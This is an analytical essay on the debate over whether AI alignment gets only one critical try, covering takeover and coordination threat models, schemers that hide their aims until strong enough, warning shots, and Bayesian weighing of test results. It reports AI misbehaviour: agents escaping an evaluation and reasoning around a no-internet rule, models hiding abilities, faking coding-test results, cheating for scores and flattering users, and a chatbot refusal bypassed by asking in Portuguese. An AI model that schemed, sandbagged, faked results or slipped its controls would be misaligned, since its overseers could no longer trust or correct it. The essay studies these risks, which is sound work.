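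Carlsmith thinks that some set of AIs will probably gain such an advantage eventually if development continues unabated. People could delay this by relying less on AI agents for protection and more on AI systems that don't pursue goals of their own, tools with verifiable properties, or human labour. They could also try to stop AIs from coordinating, which he considers a neglected research area. He thinks this could be an important defence against AIs that are only somewhat superhuman, but difficult to achieve with highly superintelligent ones.

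Yudkowsky is more pessimistic. In *AGI Ruin*, he argues that twenty superintelligences with different goals would naturally cooperate and leave humanity out. People couldn't join the bargain, he says, because they can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code. The book's online supplement adds that a scheme for AIs to police each other would itself have to work the first time.

A *short-term correlation* advantage doesn't require AIs to communicate, so Carlsmith thinks it is even harder to avoid. Many AIs are very unlikely to seek power at exactly the same moment by chance, but a common cause could lead them to do so within a somewhat longer period. A war or natural disaster, for example, might improve many AIs' chances at once. One AI's open bid for power might also prompt others to join in, or to act before its defeat made their own position worse.

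A *long-term correlation* advantage would be more worrying, because even a loose connection between the AIs' decisions would be enough. But it is also easier to prevent. If one AI escapes in January and another in July, people have six months to regain full control, whereas if the escapes are three days apart, they may still be dealing with the first.

These four types may not cover every way of losing control. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay suggested that growing AI capability might select against meaningful human control before any AI or group of AIs had a decisive advantage.

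A developer can't locate any of the four points from one model's test score. For the unilateral case, the developer would also need to know how strong the world's defences were. Coordination depends on which other AIs exist and whether they can communicate. Correlation depends on how many AIs are in use, what might set them off together, and how quickly people could contain the damage. Two worlds with the same best model could therefore be on opposite sides of the line. A world could cross it even if no developer released a new model, because a war had begun or power companies had installed more copies of an existing one.

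Test scores are still useful when they are low enough, because if a model is so weak that any number of copies would fail, the state of the world's defences hardly matters. Carlsmith expects many near-term arguments for an AI's safety to rest on claims that it couldn't do some harmful thing even if it tried. He adds that relying on such a claim to avoid disaster is, in a sense, also a critical try. How worrying this is depends on how likely the claim is to be false. For example, someone drinking from a newly bought bottle of water gets only one try at finding out whether it contains deadly poison, but it almost certainly doesn't.

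### Easy calls and hard calls

MIRI thinks it can warn people about the line without locating it. The introduction to Yudkowsky and Soares's book is titled *Hard Calls and Easy Calls*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), their easy call is that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider the timing hard to predict. On the book's page *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, they compare themselves to the physicist Leo Szilard, who wrote a letter in 1939 to warn the United States about nuclear weapons. Szilard could not have said that the first bomb would be ready for testing in six years. That information would have been very valuable, but his warning was correct without it.

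The record of AI forecasting supports Yudkowsky and Soares on this point. In 2021, users of the forecasting website Metaculus estimated that the first "truly general AI" would arrive in 2049. Their estimate moved to 2037 in 2022 and to 2033 in 2023. Superforecasters, who consistently win forecasting tournaments, gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. An AI won gold in July 2025. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that unless governments act while the date is still uncertain, they won't act at all.

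Yudkowsky argued in an older essay, *Belief in Intelligence*, that an outcome can be easier to predict than the steps leading to it. He can't predict the chess champion Garry Kasparov's moves, but he expects Kasparov to win because he knows Kasparov's goal and how well Kasparov plays. Similarly, someone whose friend is driving them to the airport may not know the next turn but knows where the car is going.

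Barnett doesn't think this argument applies to AI. Forecasters usually find the near future easier to predict than the distant future, and he says Yudkowsky has given no good reason to expect the reverse here. He accepts that there are exceptions. For example, chemists can often predict how a reaction will end better than its intermediate stages, because theory and experiment both show that the chemicals will settle into an equilibrium. Barnett has seen no comparable argument that AI leads to one predictable end regardless of how people develop it. Even if it did, he would want more evidence that the end was human extinction. He also thinks the comparison with chess assumes too much: that people and AIs are two opposing sides, that the AI wants to win, and that winning means killing everyone.

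An endpoint is easy to predict when many routes lead to it and there is plenty of time, but hard to predict when it depends on a particular sequence of events. For example, nobody can say when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, and the chance that it does so in the first minute is only 50 per cent. But the chance that it lasts an hour is less than one in a billion billion, because it would have to survive sixty such minutes in a row. If an outcome instead requires ten steps, each 90 per cent likely once the previous one has happened, the chance of reaching the end is only about 35 per cent, so a forecaster should be much more confident about the first step than about the last.

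MIRI's claim that AI will cross the danger line is more like the case of the atom. Developers could cross the line by many routes, and if one fails, others remain open. The comparison assumes that development continues and that defences don't keep pace, and people could change either. MIRI's proposed halt would stop development, and Carlsmith's advice to keep the world strong is meant to help defences keep pace.

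MIRI's forecast that everyone will then die is more like the ten steps, because AI has to cross the line and have goals that lead it to kill people, and developers have to have failed to learn beforehand how to prevent this. Yudkowsky could reply that alignment can also fail in many ways. But how many of those ways remain when AI crosses the line depends on what developers learn before then. Barnett's objection is therefore stronger against MIRI's 90 per cent than against its refusal to say where the line is.

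The comparison with Szilard defends MIRI's silence about the date, but not its silence about the level of capability. Szilard didn't know when anyone would build a bomb, but he knew that the neutron multiplication factor inside it had to exceed 1. Physicists can measure that number while it is still below 1 and watch it rise. For AI takeover, the corresponding number would have to combine the abilities of many AIs, how likely they are to act together and the strength of the world's defences, and nobody yet knows how to calculate it.

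## Does gradual progress give us more than one try?

Many of MIRI's critics expect AI to approach the danger line gradually. Developers would survive their early mistakes and learn from them, so they would have had a lot of practice by the time a failure could kill everyone. If that is right, it seems misleading to say they get only one try.

### Barak's sequence of models

Boaz Barak, who was working on alignment at OpenAI at the time, makes this objection in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*. He complains that Yudkowsky and Soares treat a continuous world as binary. He writes that AI's abilities have grown exponentially but continuously, and that different skills pass the human level at different times, so he expects no single moment when AI becomes superhuman. He adds that people use AI too, so each advance also gives them stronger defences and better tools for safety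 research.

In the discussion under the essay, Barak describes a sequence of models, M1, M2, M3 and so on, each somewhat more capable than the last. In computer security, for instance, one model might match the best human expert of 2025, a later one the best hacking team, and one later still the most capable state. He argues that developers only ever have to get from solving the first *n* problems to solving the next one, so they never have to go straight from stopping a chatbot giving out drug recipes to stopping it taking over the world.

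Barak accepts that a model might develop aims of its own and pursue them covertly. But he expects this tendency to change gradually from one model to the next, so that people could observe it well before superintelligence. He says it could stay hidden only if a model cared solely about taking over the world, identified with later models, and waited quietly for one of them to act. He replaces Bob, the mock dictator, with many Bobs who start as interns and rise to manage teams, towns and provinces. All of them would have to hide their intentions perfectly while they were still making mistakes at other things.

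Continuous progress can still be too fast to learn from. Barak mentions a hypothetical case in which one model takes eight months to train, its successor four, the next two, and so on. The endless series would take sixteen months, and every model after the third would arrive in the last two. In 2025 he saw no sign that AI was heading that way. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the forecast *AI 2027*, told Barak that he also expects fairly continuous progress. But he expects it to be so fast that people won't see an AI scheme against its developer, seize a data centre and get caught before another AI succeeds. If he did expect several such incidents, he would think people had several chances to learn how to control AIs of that power.

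MIRI gives a reason to think that AI won't stay near the human level for long. Evolution could not easily enlarge the human brain, because a bigger brain needs a wider birth canal, which would interfere with walking. Developers can sometimes give an AI ten times as much computing power just by connecting ten times as many chips. However, Clara Collier points out in her Asterisk review that AI has spent years between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, a range Yudkowsky once predicted it would cross in almost no time.

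### Microsoft and the dragons

Barnett and colleagues question whether there will be a sharp distinction between Before and After. They point to Microsoft, which nobody could simply switch off but which couldn't easily take over the world either. They argue that AIs will also go through a stage where they can resist control in some circumstances but not in others, and that people will correct them during that stage. They make a similar argument about genetic engineering. After many generations of enhancement, they say, very intelligent people could defeat everyone else, but it would be wrong to say that geneticists had only one try at making enhancement safe.

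Both comparisons make it plausible that there will be a middle range, but they are weaker evidence of how much people would learn in it. Many Microsoft employees would resign or call the police if the company began to plan a coup, but copies of an AI might not. The enhanced people are a closer match, but a generation of them that disliked the rest of humanity would have good reason to hide its dislike while it was still outnumbered.

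Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about dragons. They write that if you try to enslave young dragons, it hardly matters how quickly the dragons grow up, because the adults will "look at each other and nod and then roast you". Barnett and colleagues answer that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether slow growth would make them safer. We do know that AI has become safer through repeated correction. From GPT-1 to GPT-5, OpenAI released models, observed problems and patched them, and the models became much more controllable. This is good evidence that the method works on models that couldn't take over the world, but we have no evidence from models that could.

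Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, also argued with Yudkowsky about the dragons. The forum post *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* reproduces part of the exchange ("FOOM" is slang for an explosion in AI's abilities). Shlegeris noted that the dragons in Yudkowsky's story grow gradually. He understood Yudkowsky to be claiming that some crucial behaviour would not appear in weaker models, however hard people looked for it.

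### What counts as a try

Yudkowsky argued in his reply to Barak that even if AI improves gradually, alignment eventually has to work past the danger line, where nobody has been able to test it. "Continuous motion between those points does not change the need to generalize across them", he wrote.

One participant in the discussion doubted that the number of tries changes gradually, since it is hard to imagine an AI that kills everyone only if people fail to align it three times in a row. The participant's best guess was that the odds of surviving a failure change gradually, as in Carlsmith's succession of AIs. But developers produce separate models, so a large enough improvement from one model to the next could skip the range where survival is uncertain.

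Collier had drawn the opposite conclusion in Asterisk, writing that if AI progress is continuous, even if it is relatively fast, "it follows that we'll have more than one shot at the goal". Max Harms, an alignment researcher, replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025) that it doesn't follow. He compares the situation to an asteroid found too late for more than one attempt to deflect it. Engineers would have learned a lot from earlier space missions, but they would still get only one attempt. He thinks practice on weaker AIs would help, but that people would be failing at related and probably easier goals, and would gain no experience with an AI strong enough to take over the world.

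Harms also denies that MIRI's argument needs an AI that rapidly improves itself. In the book's story, an AI called Sable can't improve itself much until well after it has defeated humanity. A participant in a discussion of the Asterisk review adds that Sable considers rapidly improving itself but decides against it because it hasn't solved its own alignment problem. Collier still sees a sudden jump in the story, when Sable's developers set it to think for sixteen hours overnight and it works out how to change itself and get around its training. She asks why lessons from earlier models wouldn't help to contain Sable if this is only a stronger version of what those models did.

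Collier also objects to the way Harms defines the goal. She says an AI capable of taking over the world can do so by definition, but a misaligned superintelligence might not be capable of it. The biologists she has spoken to are extremely sceptical that an AI could do the bioengineering in MIRI's stories without many slow experiments. She calls takeover a "two-place function", meaning that it depends on both the AI and the world. She expects a huge range of AIs that outperform human experts but can't defeat humanity alone, and thinks the outcome will depend on how people respond to them.

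Much of this disagreement comes from conflating two claims. The first is that alignment has to work on the first critical try. The second is that experiments and failures before that try can't teach us anything about alignment. Paul Christiano, who is also quoted in *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, accepts the first claim but rejects the second, and says Yudkowsky often shifts between them.

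Harms is right about the first claim, because surviving a weak AI's failed attempt doesn't give people a second try at a strong one. He also rejects the second claim, saying that work on present systems is relevant but insufficient, and he believes Yudkowsky would agree. Collier mainly objects to the certainty in the book's title. She says she would agree with a book called *If Anyone Builds It, There's an Unacceptably High Chance We Might All Die*. Harms conceded to her that the book doesn't show that doom is certain. He wrote that it might be easy to predict that a misaligned, godlike superintelligence would win, but not to predict how good alignment science will be when somebody first builds a superintelligence.

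### Five models

In an invented example, five successive models are all misaligned, and each has a better chance of taking over than the one before. Gradual progress like this might lead either to a useful lesson or to disaster.

| Model | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Chance that it fails and people can study it |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| M2 | 1% | 99% |
| M3 | 10% | 90% |
| M4 | 50% | 50% |
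| M5 | 95% | 5% |

With the same figures in the table, the chance of a warning depends on how long a misaligned AI waits before acting. If it acts as soon as its chance of success reaches 10 per cent, M3 makes the attempt and has a 90 per cent chance of failing. If it fails, people have a record of what it did and a strong reason to stop and think. If the AI waits for 95 per cent, the first four models behave well, and M5's attempt has only a 5 per cent chance of failing.

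Surviving M3's attempt is not enough if developers then go on to build M4 and M5. They also have to learn something from M3 that works on its successors. Let *q* be the chance that they do. If they don't, and both successors try to take over, people survive both attempts only 0.5 × 0.05 = 2.5 per cent of the time. The overall chance of survival is therefore

0.9 × (*q* + (1 − *q*) × 0.025).

This is about 81 per cent if *q* is 90 per cent, and about 11 per cent if *q* is 10 per cent. The developers could also survive without learning to align M5 if M3's attempt scared them out of building it.

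A sharp edge would make matters worse, because if the chance of success jumped from 0.1 to 95 per cent, there would be no model in between to make a serious attempt that probably failed. But even if the chance rose smoothly, people could die without a warning or learn the wrong lesson from one. So the dispute between MIRI and the gradualists depends less on whether the line has a sharp edge than on when misaligned AIs would act and whether the lessons transfer.

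### When a misaligned AI would act

M3 can expect its developers to replace it, so its best choice depends on its successors. If it cares only about whether some AI with its goals takes over, acting now gives it a 10 per cent chance of success. Waiting for M5 gives it a chance equal to 95 per cent multiplied by the probability that M5 shares its goals. If we ignore the risk that someone discovers M3 in the meantime, waiting is better whenever that probability is above about 10.5 per cent. It might easily be that high for models that one company trains by similar methods.

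If each model had quite different goals, M3 would have little to gain by waiting. A commenter on Barak's essay agreed that an AI with only a 10 per cent chance of success might act because it expected stronger AIs later. The commenter thought this could produce a warning, but that an AI with a 95 per cent chance would still be a new situation.

The participant who proposed the trick in the earlier example, where the AI acts on day 23, saw that it would hardly help against a very patient AI. If the AI waits until it estimates a 99 per cent chance of success, and the developers can raise that estimate by five points, it acts when its real chance is 94 per cent.

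Barak objects to treating AI as one calculating agent. Many copies may be running at once, and several companies may have released models of similar ability. Even if every copy calculates correctly, he says, people might detect some of them. If each of 500 copies independently had a 1 per cent chance of being detected, the chance of detecting at least one would be over 99 per cent. But copies of the same model are not independent, and might all avoid the same mistake.

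Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, gave Barak a scenario in which gradual progress helps much less. He studies *schemers*, AIs that pursue hidden aims while appearing to be aligned, and wrote more about them in *Iterated Development and Study of Schemers* (2025). In this scenario, every schemer above capability level X can reliably hide, AIs can take over together only at a much higher level, Y, and the schemers are close enough allies to wait for one another. Developers can then study schemers only below X, but their methods have to work all the way up to Y.

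In the table, X might lie between M1 and M2, and Y at M5. The developers catch M1 scheming and change their training methods. M2, M3 and M4 show no signs of scheming, and the developers can't tell whether they have stopped it or taught the models to hide it. Studying models just below X doesn't solve the problem, because the developers will miss many of the schemers, and the ones they catch may differ in important ways from the ones they miss. Slower progress between X and Y would give the developers more time, but they still wouldn't see any more failures.

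Greenblatt calls this case relatively pessimistic but not totally implausible. He broadly agrees with Barak that people will probably be able to study real schemers in advance, though he expects this to be difficult and possibly very rushed. He suggests that developers might create schemers without allied goals, which would be more willing to take risks or accept a deal. Barak agreed that scheming is one of the harder things to study, and said that researchers might see it getting worse without finding a good solution. Nobody knows where X or Y lies, but if X lay above Y instead, AIs would become dangerous before they could hide reliably, and people would be much more likely to notice the danger in advance.

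### Whether the lessons carry over

The evidence from existing models is mixed. Collier could think of few cases where developers had failed to align a system because it was technically too hard. They had dealt with Sydney, for example, a hostile persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Another participant in the discussion replied that several models released in 2025 often cheated at their tasks to get a high score. The companies knew about the cheating but couldn't fix it before releasing the models. The participant did not think this showed that alignment was extremely hard, and expected the cheating to become rarer before AI became superhuman.

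Yudkowsky and Soares give an example of a lesson that failed to transfer. In late 2022, companies trained chatbots in English to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes. In 2024, users could still get the recipes by asking in Portuguese, because the chatbots could use their knowledge in that language without applying the restriction. In the book, Sable similarly develops concepts that its developers can't track with their monitoring tools. The Portuguese example shows how narrow a lesson can be. It also shows how people normally discover this, since users found the gap through a failure that everyone survived and that could then be fixed.

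A commenter on Barak's essay pointed out a similar pattern elsewhere in machine learning, where models often look good under a little pressure to score well and go wrong under more. Barak agreed that behaviour can change with scale, but he expects that developers who keep measuring it will be able to see it getting worse.

Alignment methods could also transfer perfectly to stronger AI and still not be good enough. Another participant imagined a weak AI that does various vaguely helpful things, though its goals differ slightly from humanity's. A much stronger AI with an error of the same size might get rid of people because it could then achieve its goals more completely. On this view, alignment must improve as AI becomes more powerful.

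In a passage that appears in *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, the philosopher Will MacAskill argues that gradual progress also means people don't have to align a strong superintelligence by themselves. They can first align an AI a little below the human level, then use its help to align the next one, and so on. He calls the period in between crucial because AI could do vast amounts of work and people could learn what the first superintelligences will be like.

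This plan works only if the models helping with alignment are trustworthy. In Greenblatt's case, M2, M3 and M4 could be schemers, and the developers would be asking them how to align M5. Even without schemers, small risks add up. If each of ten successive models has a 95 per cent chance of being aligned, the chance that all ten are aligned is about 60 per cent. People can fix a misaligned model before the danger line, but past it they get no second chance with each new model, even if they aligned the previous one.

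### Warning shots

A *warning shot* is a failure bad enough to alarm people but not so bad that they can't recover. In the table, a failed takeover by M3 would be a very clear one. In *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares answer "Maybe". They think it's hard to predict whether there will be major warning shots, but they don't expect them to be clear.

MIRI doubts that harm grows in proportion to capability. It argues that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet, just as primates a tenth of the way to being hominids didn't travel a tenth of the way to the moon. So passively safe AIs might never do anything unmistakably alarming. Barak expects that if AI is on course to cause human extinction, the harm it does will grow exponentially, with many bad outcomes well before extinction.

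Barak's expectation seems better founded for careless AIs, AIs that cheat and AIs that help criminals than for patient schemers, because only the schemers have a reason to wait. The other AIs' failures could well grow as people give them more to do. One of Barak's co-authors on a paper about scheming disagreed with him in the same discussion. The co-author expects observed misbehaviour to fall to zero as models get better at recognising their situation and companies do more safety training, and says "it will seem like progress". A growing series of failures would therefore support Barak, but a period with few observed failures would be hard to interpret.

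Something like a warning shot has already happened. A personal essay, *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* (2026), describes how its writer, who works for an AI safety organisation, used to scoff at the idea that an AI would break out during a laboratory evaluation. Then OpenAI's agents did it, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. One of them reasoned its way around an explicit instruction not to use the internet. This supports Barak's view that AIs will misbehave visibly before they can take over. It is weaker evidence about AIs that would wait patiently for a chance to seize power, because these agents were only cheating at a task.

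The writer thinks the incident might jolt society into action, but fears that new laws would come far too slowly. A commenter added that a serious warning can make advanced AI seem more important, and so increase the pressure to build it first. Yudkowsky and Soares also worry that people might not connect a clear disaster with superintelligence, because it would almost certainly come from a fairly weak AI. They suggest that if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies might say the world needed better AI to defend itself.

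People also have to understand a failure before they can learn from it. In 1967 a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 during a launch rehearsal. NASA's engineers knew the spacecraft so well that they could trace the probable cause to a damaged wire near a leaky coolant line, and six of the seven later missions that set out to land on the moon succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares write that when an AI misbehaves, its developers retrain it until the behaviour is rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong inside it. Barak thinks they exaggerate how mysterious these failures are. He says researchers can often trace bad behaviour to the training, as when rewarding a model for passing coding tests leads it to cheat on them. Knowing this may be enough to stop a model cheating on tests. But to know that they had removed M3's goal of taking over, rather than made it more careful about pursuing that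 goal, developers would probably need the kind of understanding NASA's engineers had of their spacecraft.

Barak says people might explain the failures away, in which case they would have had "many shots and missed them all". Yudkowsky and Soares fear the same, and give COVID as a precedent. They think the mere possibility that the pandemic began with a laboratory leak, which researchers still argue over, should have led governments to ban the riskiest experiments on viruses. Such research has largely continued.

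MIRI does think a minor disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence if officials had prepared for one. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, for example, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to and now had an excuse.

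## Does an unlocated line shield the claim from evidence?

The *insulation charge* is the objection that, as long as nobody knows where the danger line is, MIRI can place every well-behaved model on the safe side of it. No result would then ever count against the no-retries claim or the forecast built on it. Suppose a developer releases a model that behaves well for a year. MIRI can say that the model was too weak to take over, so its good behaviour reveals little about models that could. If a stronger model then behaves well for another year, MIRI can say the same again.

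### The charge

Barnett and colleagues make this charge most forcefully. They say a prediction about superintelligence is credible only if it follows from a theory that has evidence behind it, and they call the theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it predicts nothing about earlier systems. They agree that it would be unreasonable to ask MIRI for evidence from a hostile superintelligence. Millions of people already use AI every day, often in situations that never came up in training, and developers keep giving it new tools. Yet people rarely, if ever, catch an AI plotting to kill everyone.

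Barnett and colleagues also criticise MIRI's record. Yudkowsky and Soares were writing about alignment long before language models existed. The critics say the two men foresaw neither these models nor how easy it would be to make such capable ones behave in a friendly way, and afterwards said their theory had been compatible with the evidence all along. The critics leave open whether the two men reinterpreted their old claims or had made claims vague enough to fit anything, but say that in either case the theory explains results only after they arrive.

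In Barak's version, all the evidence we can gather comes from Before, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't believe this evidence generalises to After. So he gets the impression that no advance in alignment would change their minds. This would be a problem even if they had predicted every model correctly.

Lawfare's reviewer is milder, calling the book's central thesis unproven and leaving open, among other questions, what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman AI. But an unproven claim may still be testable. Nobody can prove today who will win next year's election, for example, but everybody knows that the vote count will settle it.

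Some people reject the demand for data altogether. A commenter under a copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay pointed out that a person can already think of ways a model could deceive its trainers that current models are too weak to carry out. That is a reason to worry about stronger models, and it needs no experiment. This is a fair point, but anyone who makes it should still be able to say what would weaken the argument.

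### Popper and Lakatos

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific only if it rules out something we could observe. Einstein's theory of gravity implied that starlight would bend by a certain amount as it passed the sun, and astronomers who measured it in 1919 might have found that it didn't. Popper contrasted this with Alfred Adler's psychology. An Adlerian could say that a man who drowned a child acted out of feelings of inferiority, and say the same of a man who died saving one.

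Imre Lakatos, a younger colleague of Popper's, thought that scientists can nearly always save a theory by changing some other assumption, and that sometimes they should. When Uranus strayed from the path Newton's laws predicted, astronomers supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it. They calculated where the planet had to be, and found Neptune there in 1846. Lakatos called a rescue *ad hoc* if, unlike this one, it removed the problem without predicting anything new. MIRI's explanation that a well-behaved model is still Before might be either kind of rescue, depending on whether it predicts anything new.

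### Which premises are protected

If some AI could become able to take over, it follows almost by definition that a danger line exists and that failure past it is final. Tests on weak models can't refute the line's existence, just as a thousand bicycles crossing a bridge can't show that no lorry is heavy enough to break it. Popper accepted that no observation can refute a bare claim that something exists somewhere. This does little harm here, because most of MIRI's critics don't dispute the claim. But MIRI also predicts that AI development on its present course will cross the line, and ordinary evidence can count for or against that prediction. For example, progress could stall, or defences could improve faster than AI does.

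MIRI defines the line by what an AI could do. Its claim that today's models are below the line therefore doesn't rest on their good behavior, which would make it circular. An AI that could kill everyone would be After even if it had no wish to, and if such AIs coexisted with people for decades, MIRI's forecast would be wrong. Calling a model Before also implies things that testers can check, for instance that the model couldn't meet any of the five conditions in Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, such as being able to escape and build a smarter successor.

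Not saying where the line is does protect MIRI's claim when people disagree about what a model could do. Suppose a company announces that its model could have taken over at any time in the past five years and chose not to. MIRI could reply that the model would have failed. Nobody would let the model try in order to find out, so without an agreed sign of ability, the two sides could argue indefinitely. MIRI could also lose this argument but never visibly win it, because nobody will be left to record the result if its forecast is right.

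Nobody can test transfer directly from Before, but indirect evidence can support or weaken it. Much of this evidence concerns MIRI's comparison with human evolution. Barnett and colleagues argue that natural selection can act only on the genome, which holds very little information compared with the brain and nothing a person learns in life, while training directly adjusts every connection in a neural network. They think training is therefore more like a child's upbringing, whose results are often predictable. For example, people who grow up in a culture that condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too.

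In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a point-by-point reply, S.K. objects that upbringing is less reliable than this and gives extramarital sex as a counterexample. Both sides are now arguing about how closely training controls what a mind comes to want, and people can study that question in existing models.

Soares (2023), in *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*, offers a different kind of indirect evidence, the record of scientific theories in new conditions. Physicists had repeatedly confirmed Newton's mechanics, but it gave wrong answers at high energies. Soares expects that humanity's first theory of how artificial minds change as they become superintelligent will do no better than first theories usually do. Quintin Pope, who co-wrote the essay Soares was criticising, replied in the comments that human values are easy for a network to learn, so developers will get an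 aligned AI before they get one capable of destroying civilisation. This claim is also at least partly about what happens Before, and researchers can look for signs of it.

People outside MIRI have also drawn conclusions from such evidence. According to Patel's interview with him, Christiano thinks no single current approach is more likely than not to let people control a superintelligence. He also thinks that fixing the ways models cheat and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models. Someone can therefore take present successes seriously and still doubt that they will last. How much those successes should count depends partly on arithmetic.

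### What one well-behaved model is worth

To update a belief by Bayes' rule, we divide the probability of the observation if the belief is true by its probability if the belief is false, then multiply the belief's prior odds by the result.

Suppose someone is 90 per cent confident that today's alignment methods will fail After, which is odds of 9 to 1. A new model then passes a set of alignment tests. If the methods are going to fail, the chance of a pass was 90 per cent, because a misaligned model would usually pass too. If they are going to work, it was 95 per cent. The new odds are

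9 × (0.90 ÷ 0.95) ≈ 8.5 to 1,

or about 89.5 per cent. Ten passes would lower the figure to about 84 per cent if each one were independent evidence. But if a misaligned model would have passed only 30 per cent of the time, a single pass would be enough to lower it to about 74 per cent.

The table gives the person's confidence that the methods will fail After, starting from 90 per cent. In every row, the chance of a good result is 95 per cent if the methods are going to work.

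| Chance of a good result if the methods will fail After | After one good result | After ten independent good results | After one bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 90% | 89.5% | 84% | 94.7% |
| 30% | 74% | less than 0.01% | 99.2% |

In the top row, aligned and misaligned models are equally likely to pass, so the result is no evidence either way and the person is right to ignore it. MIRI is accused of insulating its claim from evidence by treating every possible test as if it belonged in that row.

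Barnett and colleagues disagree with MIRI mainly about the figure in the first column. They say that MIRI's theory would "most naturally predict" that people catch AIs plotting, which puts the figure low. Yudkowsky and Soares put it high. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, on the book's website, they write that an AI's insistence that it is friendly is "just not very much evidence", because its developers trained it until it talked that way.

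The right figure for how likely a misaligned model is to behave well depends on the test. S.K. points out that no existing model could survive without people, so a model that destroyed humanity would gain nothing by it. Leading models also often detect when they are being tested. Both facts make good behaviour likely even from a misaligned model. Training on similar tests has the same effect, since the model may have learned only how to pass them. The figure falls if the model believes it has a real opportunity to misbehave, has something to gain from taking it, and can't hide its reasoning from the testers.

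So a chatbot that is polite to a customer belongs near the top of the table. A test that gives a model a convincing chance to escape, and lets researchers read its reasoning as it decides, might belong near the bottom. Critics who want to change MIRI's mind need more tests like this. To dismiss one, MIRI should explain why a misaligned model would have passed it.

Erdil, one of Barnett's co-authors, was still debating this in November 2026. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed on more than expected. But they still disagreed in an important way about how well future AIs will treat people, and how relevant it is that current ones mostly seem nice.

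Barnett and colleagues have another reply to MIRI's discounting of friendly behaviour. If a co-worker brings homemade cookies to the office, they say, it could be a plot to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence. The comparison supports a slightly different point. A poisoner would bring cookies just as readily as a kind co-worker, so the cookies are no evidence of kindness. We eat them because hardly any co-workers are poisoners. Yudkowsky and Soares may therefore be right that friendly behaviour proves little, but they still have to justify starting from 90 per cent. That figure rests on their arguments about training and evolution. If Barnett and colleagues are right about the genome, that should lower the figure more than another year of friendly behaviour from chatbots would.

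### Why ten models are not ten pieces of evidence

The calculation for ten models assumed that each result was independent. Real results aren't, because a few companies build most models, using similar methods and data, and then run similar tests. Ten models can therefore all pass because their tests miss the same problem. In the discussion under Barak's essay, Kokotajlo pointed out that these tests catch some kinds of misalignment and miss others. Each generation might therefore look better aligned than the last while the kinds that nobody can test for get worse.

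An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that if the methods are going to fail After, there is an 80 per cent chance that misaligned models are all patient enough to pass every test. Otherwise, each model independently has an even chance of slipping up. A single model then passes 90 per cent of the time, as before, because 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, but the chance that ten models all pass is still about 80 per cent. Suppose also that if the methods are going to work, the results are linked so that all ten models pass 95 per cent of the time. Ten passes then lower the person's confidence only from 90 to about 88 per cent. A thousand passes would still leave it at about 88 per cent, because the patient models would pass every test.

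The person in this example has a defensible reason to give almost no weight to good behaviour, however much of it there is. Other evidence could still change the person's mind, because the result depends heavily on the 80 per cent. For instance, researchers could train some models to hide a goal, then ask a separate team to identify them. If the team usually succeeded, misaligned models would be less likely to pass every test, and a record of passes would be stronger evidence. If the team usually failed, the clean record would deserve little weight, and MIRI would have a measurement to support discounting it.

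### When bad behaviour can count for more

Yudkowsky and Soares count some of what today's models do as evidence. The same page lists six kinds of bad behaviour that, they write, look just like what their theory of "alien drives" predicts. An early version of Claude Opus 4 hid its abilities and tried to write self-spreading malware. Claude 3.7 Sonnet faked the results of coding tests. In one user's account, it apologised when caught and then cheated again in places harder to spot. Other chatbots flattered their users or fed their delusions, and Grok called itself "MechaHitler". It may seem unfair to count all this as evidence while calling friendly behaviour noisy.

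Some of the difference is legitimate, because a rare result can be much stronger evidence than a common one. With the first pair of figures, a misaligned model misbehaves 10 per cent of the time and an aligned one 5 per cent, so a single bad result doubles the odds and raises the person's confidence from 90 to 94.7 per cent. It would take about thirteen good results to bring it back to 90. Soares made this point with squirrels. He wrote that their failure to invent birth control is "no substantial evidence" against the theory that smarter squirrels would. A squirrel that did invent it would be strong evidence for the theory.

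Developers also work hard to make their models look normal, but Yudkowsky and Soares write that "the weirdness keeps leaking out anyway". Behaviour that persists despite training against it is more informative than behaviour the training rewarded.

But if bad results are evidence of misalignment, good results must be evidence against it, and the more common misbehaviour is, the more its absence should count. Suppose misaligned models misbehave in 80 per cent of tests and aligned ones in 40 per cent. A bad result still doubles the odds of misalignment, but a good one now divides them by three, which lowers the person's estimate from 90 to 75 per cent. So MIRI can't claim both that its theory makes frequent misbehaviour much more likely and that long stretches without misbehaviour are very weak evidence against the theory.

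A list of failures is also hard to interpret without knowing how many tests people ran. With the original figures of 10 and 5 per cent, six failures in twenty independent tests would multiply the odds in MIRI's favour by about thirty. Six failures in a hundred would lower those odds by a factor of about two and a half, because MIRI's theory predicts ten. Barnett and colleagues say that the behaviour on the list is rare. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a note that Claude appears so often because Anthropic is the only company setting up the relevant experiments. The length of the list therefore depends partly on how much testing people have done.

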